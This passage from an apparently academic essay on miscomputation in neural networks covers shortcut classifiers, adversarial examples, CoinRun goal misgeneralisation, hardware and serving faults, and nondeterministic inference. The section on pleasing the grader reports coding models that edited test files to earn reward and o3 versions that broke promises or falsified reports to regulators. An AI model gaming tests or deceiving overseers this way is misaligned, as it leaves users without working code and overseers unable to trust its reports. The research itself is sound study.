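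Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a simple classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using activations from an early layer of Inception, Google's pretrained image network. On 60 new photographs, it labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and a husky otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose. The researchers then showed ten of its labels to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight labels were correct, but a wolf without snow was labelled a husky and a husky on snow was labelled a wolf. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. The students then saw the same labels with explanations from LIME, a method that estimates which parts of an image most affected the label. After that, only 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

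In the same study, a classifier learned an unintended function without anyone arranging it. It was trained to tell posts in an online discussion group about Christianity from posts in one about atheism. It got 94.0% of new posts right, but only 57.3% of web pages on the two subjects, where guessing would get half. The posts contained headers and authors' names that identified the group and that web pages lack. A second version, trained after someone had removed many of these clues, got 69.0% of the web pages right but only 88.6% of the posts, so a test on posts alone would have favored the first version, even though it did worse on web pages.

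### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered in a way that changes a network's answer. Unlike the snow in the husky photographs, the alteration is too slight for people to notice. In one widely cited case, a network that had recognised a panda called the altered picture a gibbon. Many researchers treated such answers as bugs, caused by too little training data or by the mathematics of very large inputs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the networks were often responding to something real.

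They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image x, such as how furry it looks. If the two classes have labels y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful when the average of y·f(x) is above zero, which means that it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an adversary has made the most damaging small change δ that the rules allow:

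average of [ minimum over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

A feature can be useful without being robust. Suppose 10,000 independent features each favor the right class by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Each predicts little alone, but their sum has an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, so it almost always favors the right class. An adversary who can shift each feature by 0.1 toward the wrong class can change the sum's average to −500, which makes the sum almost always wrong.

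To test whether networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues started with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they picked a target class, altered the photograph imperceptibly until the network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the resulting collection looks badly mislabelled, with a dog labelled "cat", for example. They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The new network got 63.3% right when they had picked the target classes at random, and 43.7% when they had used a fixed rule, such as relabelling every dog as a cat. Normal training gives 95.3%, and guessing gives 10%.

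The lower figure is the better evidence. With random targets, the alterations may slightly strengthen visible features of the target class, and Gabriel Goh showed that a network can learn a little from this leakage. The fixed rule excludes that explanation, because if every dog in training has the label "cat", a network that learns from visible shapes will label an ordinary dog "cat". To get ordinary dogs right, it must have learned from the imperceptible patterns. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that these patterns are predictive features of the photographs, and that networks use them because ordinary training reinforces any feature that improves accuracy. They call adversarial examples a human phenomenon, since the surprise comes from our own sense of which pictures are alike.

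Eric Wallace objected that the second network was only copying the first, because the wrong labels carried information the first network had learned from correct ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the copied features could help classify ordinary photographs only if they were useful for that task. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that exploit no useful feature. They do not fool other networks, and a network trained on them learns nothing useful. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and said they had never meant that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. Their conclusion, which is narrower than the original paper's title, is that some adversarial examples exploit useful features, so removing every bug would not remove all adversarial examples.

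*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) suggests that some of the patterns may be artefacts, a category between real features and noise. Artefacts arise from the interaction between an instrument and what it measures. A lens flare in a photograph is reliable evidence of a bright light, though the scene contains no glowing disc. Another of Buckner's examples is the Gibbs phenomenon. If one builds a signal with sudden jumps by adding sine waves, the sum overshoots at each jump by about 9% of the jump's height. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot but never removes it. The overshoot shows where the jump is, though the original signal has no peak there.

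Buckner connects this with Nelson Goodman's riddle about induction. Every emerald seen so far has been green, but each has also been "grue", meaning green before some future date and blue after it. The evidence fits both words equally well, but we project only "green" to future emeralds. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has given us a sense of similarity that usually picks out features worth projecting. Networks don't share that history, so they may detect real patterns that we cannot, or they may project artefacts. Buckner thinks researchers need a theory of the artefacts of deep learning before they can tell which of these a network is doing.

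The relabelling experiment is consistent with both possibilities, because an artefact that similar networks all produce would also help to predict the labels of new photographs. More direct evidence comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which reports that non-robust features extracted from networks trained on labels are much less useful to networks trained in other ways. That would be surprising if the features belonged to the photographs alone.

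Both this debate and the practical problem remain unresolved. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 found no clear winner between attacks and defences. If the patterns are real, a network that labels an altered dog "cat" has correctly detected a sign of cats in a picture of a dog. If they are artefacts, the wrong label is more like the Pentium's wrong quotients, because both result from a peculiarity shared by many copies of an instrument. On either account, the network correctly applies the function it learned.

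### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left, avoids obstacles and monsters, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it on 100,000 automatically generated levels. The agents received a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and no other reward. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

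Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from a loss of skill, in which an agent gets stuck or dies in a new level. This agent still plays well, but towards the wrong goal. It is like a calculator that computes something other than addition, rather than one that has stopped computing. They try to make the distinction exact by comparing two probabilities for the path τ that the agent takes. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some goal from a list of possible goals. The second, p_dev(τ), is its probability if the agent is only following a fixed set of responses to what it meets. If the reward is low and p_agt(τ) is higher than p_dev(τ) on average, they count the case as goal misgeneralisation.

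In a test of the definition on a 20-by-20 grid maze, a path to the goal's former location scored 0.9999 for being goal-directed. The path of a policy that had memorised one route and otherwise moved at random scored 0.07. The calculation is impractical in a game like CoinRun, and its result depends on which goals are on the list of candidates.

The agent in CoinRun might also have been heading for the wall rather than pursuing the goal "run right", so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. This supports "run right" as the goal of the actor, the part of the system that chooses moves. A second part, the critic, estimates during training how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. The two parts had therefore learned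 different substitutes for the coin. The critic's error is easier to establish than the actor's, because a high estimate in front of a wall with no coin is false, whereas the actor outputs moves, which are neither true nor false.

Small changes in training alter the result. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), another agent came to pursue the coin after further training, without reward feedback, in levels where the coin had been moved. Sometimes more variety is needed. In a maze game with cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

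In another of their mazes, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow line, so its training did not settle whether colour or shape mattered. When the researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. They call this goal misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

### Errors without a specification

For conventional software, Wiggershaus, in *Towards a Unified Theory of Implementation*, describes a view on which the programmers' specification provides the criteria for correctness and malfunction. Buda and colleagues argue that a learned model has no specification of this kind, because its function emerges from training. If one called the result of training its specification, the model would always meet it, just as Dewhurst's damaged gate always follows the rule of its own structure. They therefore judge the model together with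 the training sample and the "training engine", which is the procedure that fits the model to the sample. Their taxonomy replaces the older one for conventional computers with three kinds of error:

- An error of design lies in the sample or the engine. It may be an inconsistency, such as a loss that does not suit the network's output layer, or an omission, such as missing data.
- An error of prediction is an output that differs from the true answer.
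- An error of justification is a correct output that the model reached for the wrong reasons.

They add two kinds of miscomputation that depend on people. An implementation miscomputation occurs when some part of the system implements the designer's intentions badly, as judged by the facts or by an ideal of fairness. An instruction miscomputation is an output that conflicts with what a user asked for or knows. When they asked an image generator for "a person holding a knife", it drew cartoon characters with wooden spoons. They suspect automatic measures against bias were responsible, because adding "in the kitchen" produced realistic people with knives.

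The snow classifier fits all three of Buda and colleagues' categories, although they treat it as an error of justification. Its eight correct answers in the students' test were errors of justification, and its two wrong answers were errors of prediction. Both kinds of error resulted from the choice of photographs, which the taxonomy counts as an error of design. The categories overlap because "design" refers to a cause, while "prediction" and "justification" refer to what is wrong with an output. The overlap is harmless as long as nobody expects each failure to have only one label.

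Buda and colleagues treat adversarial examples as errors of prediction, which is reasonable for the altered pictures. But if Ilyas and colleagues are right, networks also use imperceptible patterns to classify ordinary photographs correctly. Unless these patterns are better reasons than snow was for answering "wolf", many of an ordinary image classifier's correct answers are errors of justification. The patterns may be better reasons, because they work on photographs the network has never seen, whereas snow indicated wolves only in a few selected pictures. However, those unseen photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs. The clues in the discussion groups also worked on new posts, but failed on web pages.

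The category of prediction errors has another weakness, which is that it includes errors made when nothing in the system has gone wrong. Buda and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they call prediction errors inevitable. They write the true answer as Y = F(X) + ε, where F(X) is what one can work out from the input and ε is noise from unobserved factors. Even a classifier that had learned F perfectly would sometimes be wrong. If nine out of ten blurred shapes are wolves, "wolf" is the best answer for all of them, but it is false for one in ten, and better training would not have prevented those errors.

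The CoinRun agent fits the taxonomy least well, because the taxonomy was made for systems that output answers, and a jump to the right has no true label. Shah and colleagues note that the coin is always at the right-hand end in the game's default levels, so the training levels were a complete sample of the game as it stood. They could be called incomplete, and the failure an error of design, only relative to levels that researchers made later. Similarly, the flawed Pentiums may have become dysfunctional only when Intel produced a corrected version.

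### Which standard applies

Judged by their training examples, neither the snow classifier nor the CoinRun agent made a mistake. The presence of snow matched the label "wolf" in every training photograph, and the agent got its reward at the right-hand end of every training level. The altered dog is harder to judge this way, because its visible features resemble those of the dogs in the training data, while its imperceptible features resemble those of the cats.

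Whether a system has failed by its loss or reward depends on whether that means the score in training or the rule used to calculate it. An agent that always runs right can score as high in training as one that seeks coins. But the rule rewards touching a coin wherever it is, so running past the coin is a failure by that rule. A theory that bases function on history could also find a failure here. Millikan might say that running right persisted in training because it led to coins, so the agent fails when it runs past one, even though training never penalised this. Neander would consider what the agent was able to respond to, and would find no malfunction if the coin's appearance never made any difference to it.

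Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a badly specified reward, where the reward rule itself gives unintended behaviour a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained to write code. The reward depended on whether the code passed a set of tests, and both models learned to edit the test files. Editing the tests earns the full reward, in training and afterwards, but doesn't produce the working code the designer wanted.

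A designer can also have more than one standard for a classifier's answers. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier that would mistake a husky on snow for a wolf. They could still call that answer wrong, because the task they gave the classifier was to tell wolves from huskies. Similarly, an actor playing a bad pianist hits notes that are wrong for the sonata because the play calls for them.

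Users judge a system by their own purposes. Someone who wanted to sort holiday photographs by season could use the snow classifier as it is, and someone who only wanted to get through the levels of CoinRun would be satisfied with the agent. These judgments need not be arbitrary, because once someone has said what a system is for, whether it serves that purpose is a matter of fact, and one that is easy to check for both of these systems.

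### Pleasing the grader or serving the user

A model's purpose is harder to check when two purposes lead to the same behaviour. Language models learn partly from a grader, an automatic process that scores their outputs. A model that tries to do what users want and a model that tries to please the grader will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. Højmark and colleagues call the second tendency reward-seeking and give an example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. A version of OpenAI's model o3 received a request for a random odd number, next to a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4.

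Such notes are generally a poor test, because a capable model may disbelieve them or suspect that someone is testing it. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what models believed by training them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks. The documents described what the grader and other parties preferred but never how a model behaved, so the model could not simply imitate behavior it had read about.

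Most of the preferences concerned harmless matters of style in the programming language Python. For example, a programmer can build a list with an explicit loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension. Suppose that a model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and starts to write more of them. It may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. To separate the two explanations, the researchers trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learned the reverse. If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the measure is

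gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

If the copies write comprehensions 90% and 10% of the time, the gap is 80 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap. If the gap is zero, either the two beliefs have no effect or their effects cancel out.

The researchers first tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which they attribute to its weak training. They also tested the method on Redwood's two models. For one, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points to 86 after the model learned to edit tests. For the other, the gap rose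 only from 2 to 15.

They then examined four stages of a training run in which o3 learned from rewards, without any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest stage to the latest, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

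Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Stage of training | Promise broken when the grader is said to reward finishing the task | Promise broken when the grader is said to reward honesty |
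|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before reading any of the documents, the late model broke its promise about as often as it did in the 87% condition. It therefore already behaved as if finishing the task were what counted, and the belief that the grader rewards honesty is what changed its behaviour. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators, the gap was also small at the early stage and large at the late stage.

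These results come from a single training run, and the extra training might have changed more than the intended beliefs. But Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations for the growth, including that later models absorb documents better, and found none adequate. Like the permeable wall in CoinRun, their method creates a situation in which two functions that agreed in training give different outputs. In the terms of Buda and colleagues, a late model that keeps its promise only because it thinks the grader rewards honesty makes an error of justification.

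Breaking the promise is a failure by the standards the documents attribute to OpenAI's leadership. Whether it is also a failure by the standard of the reward depends on the real grader, and the models' beliefs about the grader came from invented documents. If the real grader rewards honesty, a copy that breaks its promise in order to score well will score badly, but it will still have acted correctly on what it believed, like the till that correctly adds up a mistyped price.

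## Language models served by faulty hardware and software

The CoinRun agent and the versions of o3 ran exactly as their weights determined, so any fault lay in what they had learned. Faults in the chips or programs that run a language model can also make it give bad answers, even when nothing is wrong with its weights.

### Standards at different levels

Running a language model involves several levels, each with its own standard. An arithmetic unit on a chip should return the sum or product of the numbers it receives, rounded by a fixed rule. A compiled program should do what the engineers' code specifies. The running model should give each possible next token the probability its weights determine. The product, such as a chat service, should give people good answers.

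The lower standards are much clearer than the higher ones. *When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) describes this contrast for networks whose units are separate physical components. A unit is correct if it carries out the computation assigned to it, and it fails if it stops or sends some other value. The network as a whole should approximate a target function, but engineers know that function's values only for the training examples. They can therefore tell that a unit has failed without settling what the network should have learned. Similarly, a chip that adds 7 and 5 and gets 13 has made an error, even if it is unclear whether the agent running on it was meant to collect coins or run right. Faults in hardware and software are therefore the clearest candidates for miscomputation in neural networks.

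A failure at one level need not break the standard above it. For a network with one hidden layer, whose activations lie between 0 and 1, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that the output stays acceptable if the number of units that stop is at most

(ε − ε′) / w

Here ε′ is a limit on the trained network's error, ε is the largest acceptable error, and w is the largest weight leading to the output. If ε′ is 0.01, ε is 0.05 and w is 0.008, any five units can stop working and the network as a whole will still meet its standard, even though each of those five fails to meet its own.

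### Three faults in serving Claude

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes in unusual detail three faults that made the Claude models' answers worse in August and September 2025.

| | Misrouted requests | Corrupted tokens | Compiler fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
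| Symptom | Worse answers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | Likely tokens missing from the choice |
| Remedy | Corrected routing, from 4 to 18 September | Change reversed by 2 September | Change reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The misrouted requests were short ones sent to servers set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that would accept up to a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

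In this case the routing software failed to meet its standard. Tucker could say that the router miscomputed, since it should have chosen other servers. Dewhurst would say that the router followed the logic it contained and that the engineers made the mistake. Neither has reason to say that the servers miscomputed, because they only received requests they were not meant to handle, which is closer to an error of use.

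The corrupted tokens came from a misconfigured change meant to make the servers faster. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a Thai greeting might appear in an English answer. This was a serving fault because the same weights, run properly, would have made the greeting improbable. The greeting alone would not show this, since a network could learn to produce one. On Tucker's view, the running model miscomputed by the standard of its own weights, regardless of what Claude ought to write. Dewhurst would again blame the engineers, because the servers carried out the configuration they were given.

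The history of the compiler fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its servers running on TPUs, Google's AI chips, sometimes dropped the most probable token when a parameter called temperature was set to zero. Claude normally chooses each token at random from the most probable ones, but at temperature zero it should always choose the most probable. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the cause to rounding. The program computed probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler had converted some operations to 32 bits. Operations that should have identified the same token as most probable then gave different results, and the most probable token could be dropped.

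A compiler setting that is on by default permits this extra precision, so Anthropic concluded that the behaviour it had been treating as a bug was expected. In late August it deployed a rewrite that dealt with the rounding, and removed the workaround. Removing the workaround exposed a second fault, in a fast approximate procedure for finding the most probable tokens. The procedure may be inaccurate about the least probable tokens it selects, but for certain models and numbers of simultaneous requests it returned completely wrong results. The code worked correctly on ordinary processors, but on TPUs its behaviour changed with the operations that ran before and after it, and with whether debugging tools were on.

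Both faults removed the most probable token, but they violated standards at different levels. In the first, the compiler met its specification, but Anthropic's program failed because its programmers had assumed equal precision throughout. Some calculations were more accurate than they needed to be, and this caused the fault. In the second, the compiled procedure did not do what its developers had specified. Tucker can count both as miscomputations in choosing tokens, but only the second as a miscomputation by the compiled procedure. Dewhurst would call both design errors, since the chips carried out the instructions they received.

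Users noticed the problems before Anthropic's tests detected them. Complaints began in early August but looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the company began investigating only late in the month. Its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test of the final answer may miss a wrong token along the way. The evaluations were also noisy, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody connected them with that day's routing change. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working implementation from a broken one. This is easier than judging whether a model is good, because the implementation can be compared with the same weights on a working server.

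### Chips that return wrong numbers

The compiler fault occurred on chips that worked correctly. A faulty chip can also return a wrong number without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. Some causes are brief, such as a cosmic ray that flips one bit. For lasting causes, *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) lists manufacturing defects that escaped testing and circuits that wear out with age. A lasting defect may cause errors only at certain temperatures or voltages, or with certain inputs.

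Checking for results that are not valid numbers catches very few silent corruptions. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. Only 1.01% of the silent corruptions produced infinity or the marker for "not a number", and the rest produced values that looked ordinary.

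Engineers therefore compare a chip's results with those of other chips, or with its own results when it repeats the same work. While training its Gemini 2.5 models, Google immediately repeated any step with suspicious statistics and compared checksums from each chip to find the faulty one. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), this identified faulty chips within minutes, whereas finding them in earlier runs could take many hours. Laguna's developers kept several copies of the weights during training and regularly checked that they were identical to the last bit. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one machine whose wrong arithmetic pushed the size of the gradients, the numbers that determine each change to the weights, to about a million. The same machine had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs.

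Comparing the outputs of several copies detects operational malfunctions even when nobody knows the right answer in advance. It misses design errors, because every copy shares them. The original Pentiums, for example, would all have returned the same wrong answer, 1.33373907.

A single chip rarely corrupts data silently, but large training runs use many thousands of chips. In *Gemini* (2023), its first report on those models, Google expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two. Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent corruption, as Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. For Gemini 2.5, Google repeated the steps that looked suspicious, about 0.25% of the total, and found real hardware corruption in 6% of them, or roughly one in every 6,700 training steps. That figure omits any corruption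 too slight to look suspicious. The problem also recurs with new hardware. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent corruption among the faults that Meta had to resolve when it began training on a recent AMD chip.

A worn arithmetic unit is a larger version of Dewhurst's damaged gate, and he and Tucker would disagree about it in the same way. If the defect appears only when the chip is hot, Dewhurst has to say that the unit correctly computes one function when cool and another when hot. A cosmic ray that flips one bit in a sound chip is hard for both of them to account for, as is the burst of interference in an undamaged gate.

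Programmable machines also raise a difficulty for Dewhurst's argument that a mechanism can follow only the rule it embodies. The machine's memory holds both the instruction to multiply and the weights to multiply by. When the arithmetic unit returns a wrong product, the machine departs from an instruction that is physically inside it. Dewhurst could answer that a pattern of bits is an instruction to multiply only because designers made chips respond to it by multiplying, and that in this chip the pattern now means something else. But if the chip errs in one step out of a thousand, the pattern would have to change its meaning for that step and then change back.

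### Faults in training and faults in use

When a chip fails while a model is answering a question, the error ends with that calculation unless it corrupts something in memory. Errors during training can outlast the faulty chip because they can alter the weights, and working hardware will then correctly run the altered weights.

Ma and colleagues studied such faults on fifteen machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they failed its tests. Each one trained a model alongside a healthy machine, with the same data and the same order of operations, so that any difference had to come from the hardware. Within a single step, the error in the gradients never exceeded 5.1% of their size. The training loss stayed almost identical to that of the healthy machine, but the weights drifted steadily apart. They drifted at similar rates on most of the machines, although some machines made far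 more errors than others. Ma and colleagues infer that the faults only start the divergence, and that the way the loss varies with the weights then makes it grow.

They also used the machines to train Mistral-7B, an existing language model, further on sets of questions. On one set, the model trained on the healthy machine got 90.8% right. Most of the faulty machines produced models that did about as well. Their answers differed from those of the healthy machine's model no more often than did the answers of a model trained on the same examples in a different order. One machine produced a model that got nothing right, because its loss jumped too near the end of training to recover.

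Simulations give similar results. Tyagi and colleagues ran 7,664 small training runs, each with one lasting fault of a kind derived from a simulated chip. Depending on the number format, 57% to 76% of the runs produced a model that predicted text as well as it would have without the fault. Some of the other runs finished normally but produced much worse models, and a few models that predicted text normally did worse on other language tests. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that redoing a suspicious step removes nearly all the harm. In their smallest model, frequent faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and redoing the flagged steps brought it back to 3.50.

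The chip clearly broke a standard during these runs, but it is less clear that the resulting weights break one. If engineers specify the data, their order and every operation, only one set of weights is correct, and a model that drifted has the wrong ones. But engineers who would have accepted another order of examples just as readily have no reason to regard the drifted weights as a mistake. The model that got every question wrong is different, because it fails at the task it was trained for. Tucker could say that it miscomputes whenever it answers, even on sound machines. Dewhurst would compare it to a badly designed device, although nobody designed the flaw. Every copy of the model has the same flaw, as with the Pentium's table.

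Faults that occur while a model is in use can also have lasting effects if they alter something that many calculations share. Companies often put the same standing instructions before every user's request. To save time, a server processes these once and keeps the intermediate results in memory. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) reports that most flips of a single bit in these results change the answers to exactly those requests that share the instructions, without making the text look garbled. Not all of these changes are harmful. For one kind of flip, 2.3% of the changed answers to programming problems went from right to wrong, compared with 59% of those to short factual questions. In a test where the model had to refuse medical questions, 11 of 30 flips led it to refuse but then add a medical claim.

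Each of these flips violates the standard for memory, which is to return what the program stored. If the answer changes but is still correct, the running model has departed from its weights, but the product is still fine. Tucker can accept both claims because the model and the product are held to different standards, and the weights themselves remain intact throughout.

### Identical requests and different answers

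Each fault described so far broke an identifiable rule. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI developer Thinking Machines, describes a harder case, in which the hardware and software work as they should but identical requests still get different answers. The company's researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common occurred only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

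The difference comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The exact sum is 1,008, so both orders give a wrong total even though each addition is correctly rounded.

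A language model can respond differently to the same prompt because servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the sums depends on the size of the batch. The order in which a request's numbers are added therefore depends on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this order can decide which one ranks first, and every later token depends on the choice. Many people instead blame the thousands of operations that a GPU performs at once, which might finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines shows that this is not the main cause, since a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result.

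Whether any of the 80 answers is a miscomputation depends on the standard of correctness. The arithmetic units rounded correctly. The program had to multiply matrices, and that task doesn't fix the order of the additions. Piccinini's definition of miscomputation assumes that each input has one correct output, *f*(*i*). For this program, the definition would need a set of permitted outputs instead, and a result outside the set would be a miscomputation. By that test, all 80 answers can be correct. Users may also find them all acceptable, and Feynman was born in Queens, which is in New York City.

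It is hard to justify counting only the answer that exact arithmetic would give as right, since nobody trained the model with exact arithmetic or intended to run it that way. That standard also has a strange result. Barring exact ties, at most one of the 80 answers could be right, so at least 922 of the 1,000 responses would be miscomputations even though nothing was wrong with the machinery. The case also shows that the weights and connections alone do not quite define a network's learned function. The definition also requires a way of rounding and an order of operations, and where nobody has fixed these, the weights and connections leave a family of very similar functions.

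Tucker and Dewhurst would probably both deny that anything miscomputed, Tucker because no standard was broken and Dewhurst because he thinks nothing ever miscomputes. Tucker would still have to say which function the server computes. Given the same batch of requests, it always returns the same answers, so it computes a function of the whole batch. But a user who sends one request does not think of other people's requests as part of the input, and for that user the server computes no fixed function from requests to answers.

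Engineers can create the missing standard by making a server's answers reproducible. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In another test, this change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) applies the same approach to another widely used serving program. If a server is designed to give identical answers, a single response that began "New York City" would be evidence of a fault. Checks for silent corruption already depend on this kind of reproducibility, and the Laguna developers had to remove several sources of variation before a mismatch between copies could reliably indicate a bad machine.

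In reinforcement learning, one program often generates a model's answers and another updates the weights, on the assumption that both run the same model. If the two round differently, the second program learns from answers that a slightly different model produced. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, the reward collapsed partway through training without a correction for this difference, but training went smoothly when the two programs agreed to the last bit. In the run that collapsed, each program was acceptable on its own, but the two should have computed the same function and did not.
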